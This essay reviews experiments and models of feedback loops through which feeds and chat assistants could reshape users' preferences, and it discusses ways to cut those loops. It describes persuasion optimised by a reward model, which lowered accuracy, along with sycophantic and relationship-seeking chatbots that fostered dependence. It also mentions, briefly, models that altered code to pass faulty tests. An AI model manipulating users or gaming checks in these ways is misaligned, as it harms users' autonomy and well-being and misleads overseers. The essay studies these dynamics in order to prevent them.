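Simulated users react however researchers program them to. A closed loop can change what real people want only if its action link, the system's influence on the person, is strong enough. That influence can affect mood, beliefs, behaviour or lasting preferences, and most experiments measure only one or two of these. Someone may leave an unpleasant feed in a bad mood and feel fine an hour later, or change their opinion about a tax without wanting anything different from the app.

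Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations (SD), which compare a change with the ordinary spread between people. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about four others, and a shift of 0.03 SD would move them past about one.

### Experiments on feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock counted the emotional words in what those users then wrote (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. Word counts are a rough measure of mood, because people may match the tone of what they read without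 feeling any different. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, later expressed concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

Later experiments measured political attitudes in users who had consented to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

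*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts on X expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. In one experiment the extension moved these posts down the feed, and in another it inserted more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. Anger and sadness changed by about four to five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but a survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions.

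*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Some favoured posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, while others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties. Together they slightly reduced hostility between parties but had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

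In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' opinions on policy and current events more conservative, but switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected party identification, hostility between parties or well-being.

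| Experiment | People | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | About 690,000 | 1 week | Emotional words changed by at most 0.1 percentage points |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | No detectable change in political attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 3 days of baseline, then 7 of treatment | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 |
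| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Hostility between parties down 0.03 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Policy opinions 0.12 SD more conservative with ranking switched on, no change with it switched off |

### Why the feed results differ

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Guess and colleagues found that on Facebook it showed people more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. These changes may have pushed attitudes in different directions. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to one kind of hostile post by 91%, so they had a better chance of seeing its effect.

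Switching a ranking off is also a poor test of what it did when it was first switched on. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to X's ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. People keep the accounts they found through the ranking, which could explain why turning it off has little effect. However, the researchers did not turn the ranking on and then off for the same people. Those who started with the chronological feed had chosen it over the default ranking, so they may also differ from those who started with the ranked feed.

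Effects also depend on the outcome measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current issues but not in party identification, which the University of St.Gallen suggests may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

Preference shaping requires that a change in users also raise the system's score. The simulated recommender earned more clicks by polarizing its users, but these experiments offer little sign of that reward. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts in either direction. Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced hostility, and use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day while use of Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. X's own ranking increased engagement as it shifted opinions, but the posts it showed were also far more popular and included more entertainment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether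 the changed opinions contributed to the extra engagement.

### What one conversation with a chatbot can do

Chatbots can have much larger immediate effects on opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points.

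Personalization added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried giving models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, training them on conversations that included personal details, and using those details to select replies. No method added more than one point. This suggests that in a single political conversation, observing the user better adds little to the model's effect on them. But an assistant could learn far more over a year than a few facts about someone's age and politics, so the result doesn't rule out more effective personalization.

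The same experiments also came close to completing one cycle of a closed loop. The researchers used changes in belief from 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. In conversations with new people, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. For the open models, this selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy.

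In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with language models shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, even when the models had no instruction to persuade. Chat assistants may therefore influence opinions even though their developers don't usually give them a political goal.

Behaviour can change as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, and were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The models' advantage in changing opinions seems to come mainly from how much they can write. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

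### How long the effects last

In the 2025 persuasion experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The rest had faded.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up, and two weeks is a short time for a claim about lasting values. An opinion that lasts a month is also different from a lasting preference for the system that produced it. Someone could still favour a housing policy more than before and have no wish to talk to the chatbot again.

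### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't agreed to this. The researchers built a chatbot, which people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Of the 3,160 people in the experiment, 2,566 completed the final survey.

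The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In the same survey, a single openly persuasive conversation moved a different group by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the weak effect was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters about the economy to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, and their opinions moved no further. A passing mention may be much weaker than a sustained argument.

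People were also more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it after the study, although their use during the experiment did not fall significantly. If the chatbot had been learning from whether people kept using it, this reaction might eventually have taught it to drop the subject. A live feedback loop could therefore discourage influence that users dislike.

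This protection is weaker when the influence is pleasant. Opportunities for influence are also more common in conversations about a user's own life than in conversations about basic income, since a companion chatbot can offer affection or reassurance without the user first raising a topic like the economy.

### Weeks with a companion

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people.

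The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so the link between use and loneliness is a correlation. Loneliness may have led to heavier use, even though the analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by adjusting the internal activity of a Llama model. They changed how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it expressed emotion, used humour and showed interest in building a bond. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation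 and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to four points. Yet by the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions had a 5.8-point stronger desire for future AI companionship and reported more sadness when conversations ended. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the desire for companionship a month later.

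This experiment comes closer than the others to showing a change in preferences that could benefit the system, because people who want more AI companionship may return more often. But the chatbot did not learn from the participants, and the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial did not test whether people would choose to return more often. Participants' sadness at parting also rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

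The trial shows why the timing of feedback matters. A developer who trained on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how engaging people find a relationship-seeking chatbot later on, and one who rewarded return visits might still favour it after its appeal had faded. In the trial, neither the relationship-seeking behaviour nor access to previous chats improved emotional or social health.

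Three weeks of flattery can also change where people want to go for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot moved 0.19 SD closer to preferring AI over friends and family for personal advice. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people.

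In a separate study by the same researchers, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. A system that learned from such choices would become more sycophantic. The three-week trial had different participants, so the studies don't show that exposure to flattery makes people choose it more often.

Other trials suggest that chatbots are less effective companions, and less habit-forming, than these results might imply. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Texting another student every day reduced loneliness, but talking to a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

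Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, for about a year. Continued companionship was associated with lower well-being and less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned. The study also did not assign anyone to use the app, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to it more.

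### Do small effects add up?

If the effects of repeated use accumulate, even weak influence could matter. Suppose that each month adds an effect e, and that a fraction r of the existing effect survives until the next month. The total x then follows

x_{t+1} = r x_t + e,

and levels off at e/(1 − r). With 40% surviving, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions, the total never exceeds about 1.7 times one month's effect. With 95% surviving, it could reach 20 times. The accounts that people follow on X could keep survival high, because they continue to deliver similar posts after the original recommendation.

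This calculation assumes that each month adds as much as the last, but people may get used to the influence or start to resist it. Velez and colleagues found no clear growth over eight weeks. Stray and colleagues' rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees over months, about as large a change as Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. So far, the influence on political opinions seems to fade rather than keep growing at the same rate. The desire for companionship might differ, but the randomized trials are too short to show when it would level off.

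A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people, just as it can hide a model that targets a small minority. Use is uneven too. People in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

Kirk and colleagues found that, over a month, 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while coming to like it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is based on participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

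### An experiment on the whole loop

The researchers did not train any of these chatbots on its own users' reactions during the trial. The platforms' ranked feeds adapt to what people click and like, but the feed experiments did not separate the effect of this adaptation from the effect of the posts. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from one set of people and then helped persuade a different set. None of the researchers trained a system on people it had already changed and then observed its further effect on them.

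Velez and colleagues' chatbot platform suggests how someone could do this without a company's cooperation. Researchers could build an assistant for everyday choices, such as what to cook or listen to, and randomly assign groups of people to three versions:

- The fixed version never changes.
- The returning-user version retrains every week on its own users and rewards each answer by what they do over the following month.
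- The newcomer version retrains equally often, but only on the first-week reactions of new people. It then serves a long-term group whose reactions it never learns from.

The newcomer version can learn to give better answers, and even to influence people within their first week, but it is not rewarded for changes whose benefits come later. If the returning-user version changed its long-term users more, that would suggest that training on a longer relationship had rewarded the change. Each version would need many separate copies, because a single copy might find a strategy by luck. Twenty copies of each version, with 500 users per copy, would require 30,000 people.

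At the end, the researchers could swap assistants between groups to find out where any gain in the score came from. Let V(m, u) be the average score of assistant m with users u. "Old" is the fixed version and "new" is the trained returning-user version. "Changed" users have spent the trial with the version that learned from them, and "comparison" users have spent it with the fixed one. Then

V(new, changed) − V(old, comparison) = [V(new, comparison) − V(old, comparison)] + [V(new, changed) − V(new, comparison)].

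The first bracket measures how much better the new assistant serves people it has not influenced than the old one does, and the second measures how much higher the new assistant scores with people it has influenced. Suppose the return rate among comparison users is 50% for the old assistant and 56% for the new one, and the new assistant's own users return at a rate of 60%. Six points of the ten-point rise would come from better service and four from differences in the users. The return rates would have to include people who quit, or a version could appear to create loyal users by driving everyone else away.

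Some of those four points could reflect welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy cooking. Researchers would therefore need to measure mood, beliefs, behaviour outside the app and choices the assistant did not select, during the trial and for several months after people lost access. They would also need to examine the people who changed most, as well as the averages.

The trial would have to be large. With a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD at the usual 5% significance level requires about

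2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per group.

An effect of 0.2 SD would require about 390. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce the sample size needed, as it did for Velez and colleagues, but more people are needed when they share a learning assistant, because they are not fully independent.

Participants could consent to using an assistant that might try to influence them, without being told which version they had, and the researchers could stop any version that caused distress. Limiting the study to topics like recipes and music would keep the risks low. Loneliness and politics would be harder to study this way, because the experiment would have to let a system discover harmful ways to influence its participants.

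## Which combinations make preference shaping possible?

Without such an experiment, a system's design is the best guide to what the system could do to its users. The table compares seven designs link by link. A dagger (†) marks an entry that is at least partly an inference. All other entries are based on a published description of at least one real or experimental system.

| Design | Observes | Acts repeatedly | Measures later state | Updates | Horizon | Tied to an individual |
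|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with fixed weights | Current conversation | Within one conversation | Only if something supplies a score | Only the text in its input | One conversation† | Until the conversation ends |
| The same with memory | Current and past conversations | Across conversations | Only if its notes record results† | Stored notes | As long as notes link answers to results† | Yes |
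| Agent with memory that can start contact | Conversations and connected apps | Yes, at times it chooses | Approvals and results of tasks† | Learns from feedback, probably through notes† | Until it reaches the user's goal† | Yes |
| Click-predicting recommender | History and context | At every visit | No, only the next reaction | Retraining on logs | One step | Yes, through the history |
| Long-horizon recommender | History and context | At every visit | Later clicks or viewing | Retraining on logged sequences | Hours, in YouTube's 2018 system | Yes, through the history |
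| Model retrained on live feedback | Current conversation | Within a conversation, and whenever users return | Usually only the reaction to a reply | Shared weights | Usually one reply, but days in Ash | Weakly† |
| The same with memory | Current and past conversations | Across conversations | Reactions that earlier replies may have influenced† | Shared weights and stored notes | One reply, unless a reward or test counts return visits† | Yes |

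Models with fixed weights can adapt to a score in coding as well as in the essay experiment. In *COBALT* (2026), even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy faulty test cases. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that adapts by updating its memory. The agent asks a question if a request is ambiguous, acts on stored preferences, and revises them if the user's feedback shows that they have changed.

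OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a memory system for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users over several years. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can also carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The row for agents that can start contact has the most daggers because OpenAI has published little about how a dot's successes and failures change what it does next.

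### A worked example

Suppose a chat assistant can either serve users by only answering their questions or push them by adding affection and personal questions. Users in state A want help with tasks, while those in state B also want company. The score is how much a person uses the assistant each day.

In this invented example, serving gives a reward of 1 in state A and 0.5 in state B. Pushing gives 0.6 in A, where users find it tiresome, and 1.5 in B. All users start in A, and each push has a 25% chance of moving a user from A to B permanently. The rewards don't show whether users are worse off in B.

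A myopic learner that can see a user's state compares only today's payoffs. It serves users in state A, where serving yields 1 and pushing yields 0.6, and pushes users in state B, where pushing yields 1.5 and serving yields 0.5. Moving a user from A to B doesn't raise today's payoff, but the learner will keep pushing anyone who gets there. Learners usually try alternatives occasionally, which is enough to move users to B. If this one pushed A users 10% of the time, each would have a 2.5% chance per day of moving, and about 40% would be in B after 20 days.

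Now compare two policies that never change, one that always serves and one that always pushes. After t pushes, the chance that a user is still in A is 0.75^t, so the next push earns on average

0.6 × 0.75^t + 1.5 × (1 − 0.75^t) = 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.75^t.

Adding this up over H days gives always pushing a total of

1.5H − 3.6(1 − 0.75^H),

while always serving earns H. Over five days, pushing earns 4.75 and serving earns 5. Over six days, pushing moves slightly ahead, with 6.04 against 6, and over 20 days it earns 26.4 against 20. Each user costs up to 3.6 points to convert, compared with someone who was in B from the start, and a converted user then pays half a point a day more than serving an A user would.

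A planner that can see the user's state does better, because it can stop when pushing isn't working. With five days left, it pushes once for 0.6 points. If the user moves to B, it pushes for the remaining four days and earns 6. If not, it goes back to serving and earns 4. The average is

0.6 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.1,

which is more than the 5 points from serving. No fixed schedule of serving and pushing beats 5 over the same period, so seeing the state lowers the threshold from six days to five. Timing matters here. If the planner could infer the state only from each day's payoff, it would learn of a change a day late. Its best plan that begins with a push would earn about 4.89, so it would still serve.

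The two fixed policies could also be two versions of a product in an A/B test. Neither version plans, learns or distinguishes one user from another, but a test that compares total scores will still select pushing if it lasts six days or more. In a one-week test, pushing wins by 7.38 to 7. A test that compares only the last day's scores selects pushing if it lasts four days or more, since pushing scores 1.12 to 1 on the fourth day.

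Repeating the test later would appear to confirm the choice. After 20 days of pushing, more than 99% of the users are in B. If the company then gave some of them the serving version, that version would earn less from the first day, at 0.5 a day against 1.5 for the pushing version. The result would accurately measure what those users now prefer.

### Which links are necessary?

In the example, scoring leads to pushing only if three conditions hold. First, the system needs an action that changes users, because if pushes never moved anyone, pushing would earn 0.6 a day for ever. Second, the score must include what people do after they change. A company that scored only each user's first day would choose serving, which earns 1 that day, over pushing, which earns 0.6. Third, something has to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Without any update, a badly designed assistant might still move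 everyone to B, but not because of the score.

The people who change must also be among those whose later behaviour counts. Suppose that a fraction s of users return each day and newcomers in state A replace the rest. Under constant pushing, the share of users in B settles at the value b that satisfies

b = s × (b + 0.25(1 − b)),

and the average score is 0.6 + 0.9b. If 80% of users return each day, half of them end up in B and pushing earns 1.05, slightly more than serving. If 70% return, only 37% are in B and pushing earns 0.93. The break-even point is about 76%. The assistant does not have to recognize the returning users, because the gain appears in the average.

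The change also has to last, and how long it lasts may depend on the kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A wish for company on a lonely evening may be gone by morning, while a change in identity could last for years. If B users drift back to A with probability r each day, even while the assistant keeps pushing, the share in B settles at 0.25/(0.25 + r). Pushing then beats serving in the long run only if r is below about 31%.

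For a rough comparison, about 40% of the effect on political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it shrank by about 3% a day. At that rate, pushing once a day would earn 1.40 in the long run. With one push a month, 60% of converted users would revert between pushes, and pushing would earn only 0.86. Influence that fades this fast can therefore be worth exploiting if people use the assistant daily, but not if they use it monthly. Influence on policy opinions may, however, fade at a different rate from influence on a taste for company.

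A long horizon is necessary here only because the first pushes reduce reward. If pushing in A gave a reward of 1.1 instead of 0.6, even a myopic learner would push everyone from the first day, as in the clickbait example. When pushing reduces reward at first, the long horizon can come from the learner's own reward, from notes that connect an answer with its later result, or from a test that compares versions over a week.

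The effect doesn't require observation or memory, since the two fixed policies in the A/B test had neither, but both strengthen it. Li and colleagues hypothesize that four features could strengthen the loop in chat assistants: generating text for each user, inferring meaning from what the user writes, persistent memory, and use across many areas of life. All four improve what an assistant can observe or how it can act, but none provides a score.

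### How published taxonomies divide the same ground

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by what a system's decisions change. A sampling loop changes who uses the system, and an individual loop changes the people themselves. A feature loop changes only the data that describe them. An outcome loop changes the result the system predicts. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. A model loop changes the data used for retraining. The five types covered every example in the 24 papers reviewed, and one system can contain several types.

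Their simulations use a simple recommender that predicts whether users will be interested in an item, shows it to those whose predicted interest is above a threshold, and retrains after each round. When recommendations influenced interests, people who started above the threshold became more interested and the others became less interested. When recommendations affected only the users' click records, the system corrected an initial underestimate of one group's interest, and nobody's interests changed. When people who received no recommendation left, the less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The distinctions matter because a rise in clicks on a real platform could come from any of these processes.

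This taxonomy also allows separate feedback paths to combine, but it defines a closed loop more broadly. A fixed rule that changed people's opinions and then received different input from them would qualify, even if no score ever altered the rule. The taxonomy doesn't account for the optimization horizon, so it can identify a path through the user but can't show whether a system would gain by using it.

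Dean and colleagues are stricter about the user. Their models of interaction must include a real change in the user's internal state, so they exclude simulations in which a recommender merely revises its estimate of a fixed preference. This supports treating influence on the user as a necessary link. They are equally lenient about the score, since their definition requires the AI system only to have some internal state that responds to users, not to optimize anything.

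*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) separates reinforcing feedback, which amplifies a pattern, from optimizing feedback, which brings a system closer to its original objective. It attributes the long-term effect of interfaces on behaviour to reinforcing feedback. In the worked example the two coincide, because more B users lead to more pushing, which raises the score. Pagan and colleagues are wary of sorting loops into positive and negative, because the same system can be either at different times. They prefer to ask where the system ends up.

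The sharpest disagreement is over whether the link to an individual is necessary. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that training on averaged preferences also manipulates people, by making them more alike. It cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The worked example supports part of this argument, since the version that always pushes treats everyone identically and still changes most of them. But making people more alike is preference shaping only if it raises the system's score, and the essay result doesn't show that it does.

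### Loops that form from separate parts

The parts of a loop can come from different teams, each with a good reason for its own change. Suppose the earlier assistant has no memory, and its replies vary enough that it pushes 10% of the time by chance and otherwise serves everyone. Over 20 days, about 40% of users move to B, where they find most of its replies too brisk. At this stage, the accidental pushes are just a flaw, because the assistant averages 17.7 points per user, less than the 20 it would have earned by never pushing.

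One team adds memory, so the assistant can recognize users in B. The score doesn't change as long as the assistant keeps replying to them in the same way. Another team trains the model on ratings of single replies. If those ratings follow the daily payoffs, the model learns to push B users, who like being pushed, and to push A users less often, because each push to an A user lowers that day's payoff by 0.4 points. With enough training, it would stop moving people to B.

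A third team runs a retention test, which compares a version that still accidentally pushes A users 10% of the time with one that never does. Over 20 days, the version with accidental pushes scores 21.4 points per user and the other scores 20. The version with pushes scores higher in any test of eight days or more, so the company has a reason to keep them. Without memory and the rating reward, the same test would have led the company to remove them.

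Memory is the easiest part to replace, because the model would not need stored notes if it could recognize B users from their first message. The company could also get the same result without the rating reward by instructing the model to be affectionate with users who seem to want company.

OpenAI had similar parts in place in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's engineers made many versions of the GPT-4o update and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. The standout in the A/B test was a version called HH, which users were more likely to come back to daily, according to four employees.

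This test, together with the rating reward and the memory changes that OpenAI described, supplied the parts of a possible loop. Whether anyone's preferences changed remains unknown. People may have come back to HH because they already enjoyed flattery, which would raise retention without any shaping.

OpenAI reversed its latest choice but not the earlier ones. It went back to a March version called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Developers select whole versions of a model, so keeping a useful skill can mean keeping an unwanted habit too.

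OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends return visits as a measure. The company says it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that people returning daily, weekly or monthly shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better target than time in the app, because an assistant that solves a problem quickly can still do well. In the worked example, though, visits would rise if the assistant became more useful or if a larger share of users were in B.

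In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Employees can meet such a goal by making the assistant more useful. But if they keep whichever changes raise the number, they will also keep any that raise it by making people want more of the assistant's company, and so provide the update link in the optimization loop.

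## Where can a designer cut the loop?

A loop break is a design choice that removes or weakens one of the four links. Many breaks only reduce the reward for shaping users' preferences. In the worked example, hiding the user's state raises the pushing threshold from five days to six. An A/B test selects serving if it compares total scores over five days instead of six.

### Observation

A designer can cut the loop by giving users no persistent identity, letting memories expire, or starting every session with an empty memory. The assistant then has no notes connecting today's answer with the user's return visit next week, so it cannot tailor its influence to that user.

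A model without memory can still learn a lot within one conversation. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models without user profiles still learned to identify many susceptible users from their reactions to the first reply. A company can also count returning users without identifying them to the model, so removing memory leaves the loop over the whole population in place.

Filtering memories also makes the model less helpful. The strictest filter that Pulipaka and colleagues tried removed most of the sycophancy, but it also hid nearly all the memories that would have improved an answer. Better models might reduce this loss. Across the 18 models, avoiding harmful uses of memory was only weakly correlated with making good use of it. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful uses, and Claude Opus 4.5 was best at making good use of memory.

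Current assistants mostly leave these breaks to the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read, correct or delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, although the summary may omit details. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user must delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats.

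Editing works well against mistakes but poorly against preference shaping. If Alice's assistant has taught her to prefer reassurance, a note that she likes reassurance will look correct to her, so she won't change it.

Expiry periods can also be longer than the time a chatbot takes to change what its users want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, companion chatbots did this within four weeks. Gemini deletes a user's saved activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

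### Does a deleted chat leave the training data?

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history, but the company may already have trained on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic does not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception to deletion for chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate user setting for training. The table covers personal accounts.

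| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that don't train models | Temporary chats, which create no memories but can use existing ones | Incognito chats | Temporary chats, which Google keeps for 72 hours |
| Training on ordinary chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, who can turn it off | If the user allows it | While the Keep Activity setting is on |
| What can outlast deletion of a chat | De-identified copies, separately saved memories, and records kept for security or legal reasons | Its effect on models already trained or in training | Copies that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
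| If the user rates a reply | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the related data for five years | With Keep Activity off, Google may still use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats |

Deletion settings don't undo changes that training has already made to a model's weights. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, a morning conversation could affect the model by evening, before the user thinks to delete it.

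The exception for ratings matters most for the loop, because a user who opts out of training and then presses thumbs-up may give OpenAI a scored conversation, which is the kind of data used to train a reward model. Opting out also does little to protect the user, who still talks to a model trained on other people's conversations.

### Measurement

Breaking the loop completely at the score is most effective, because the score creates the incentive. In the path test, the designer has to remove the arrow from the user's state to the score. The system may still change people, but doing so no longer improves its score.

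One way to cut the loop is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Hired labelers haven't spent months talking to the assistant, so it can't have won them over gradually. But a single answer can still mislead them, and they know less than the user about whether it helped. A language model used as a judge can miss subtle manipulation too, as Williams and colleagues found with their filters.

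A designer can also check the outcome outside the conversation. Code can be run against tests, and a restaurant's records show whether a booking exists. If Williams and colleagues had scored their booking assistant on such records, a false confirmation would not have raised its score. They would still have had to decide how to score a user who leaves without booking. If such cases don't count, the assistant can avoid failures by talking people out of booking, much as Composer avoided bad scores by not writing code. If they count as failures, it can raise its score by talking people into bookings they don't want. Either way, the score still depends partly on what the user wants, which the assistant can influence. Many conversations, such as those about whether to confront a relative, also have no outcome that anyone could check.

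A delayed rating gives harm time to appear. A couple who gave a high rating to a false booking confirmation would probably lower it when they reached the restaurant. The relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost much of their lead in ratings over a month. But people rated a new conversation each time, so the trial does not show how they would have re-rated an old one. A delay also lets temporary influence wear off, as much of the effect on political opinions did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

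When influence lasts, though, waiting makes the problem worse. A late rating from Bob, for example, would come from the conspiracy theorist he had become. Because immediate ratings miss slow harms and late ones can miss the user's original objection, collecting both would at least show when they differ. Delayed ratings also slow the developer down, and some users will never answer the later question.

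Finally, a company can stop rewarding time spent and return visits. This removes the most direct reward for making people want more of the product. Other signals can bring part of it back, because people who like a reply are often the ones who return. Meta's researchers chose to train on heart reactions partly for that reason. The company also loses useful information, since people come back to things that work, so it would need another way to notice that an assistant had become useless.

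### Update

A model with fixed weights can't learn new habits from its users while they use it. But its stored notes and the developer's instructions to it can still change.

Freezing the weights also does not prevent selection between versions. If a company tests two frozen versions, keeps the one that brings more people back and builds the next candidates from it, all of those candidates inherit the behavior that brought people back, even though no model learned from users.

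A company can close this route by changing what it measures when it compares versions. According to OpenAI, its A/B tests in 2025 measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A company could drop usage patterns and keep testing for speed or errors. It could also stop releasing new versions, but then every existing fault would remain.

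Retraining less often has mixed effects. It allows fewer rounds of selection, and in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners passed the tests more often when rounds were further apart. But people also spend longer with each version before the next round, so the score includes more of that version's delayed effects.
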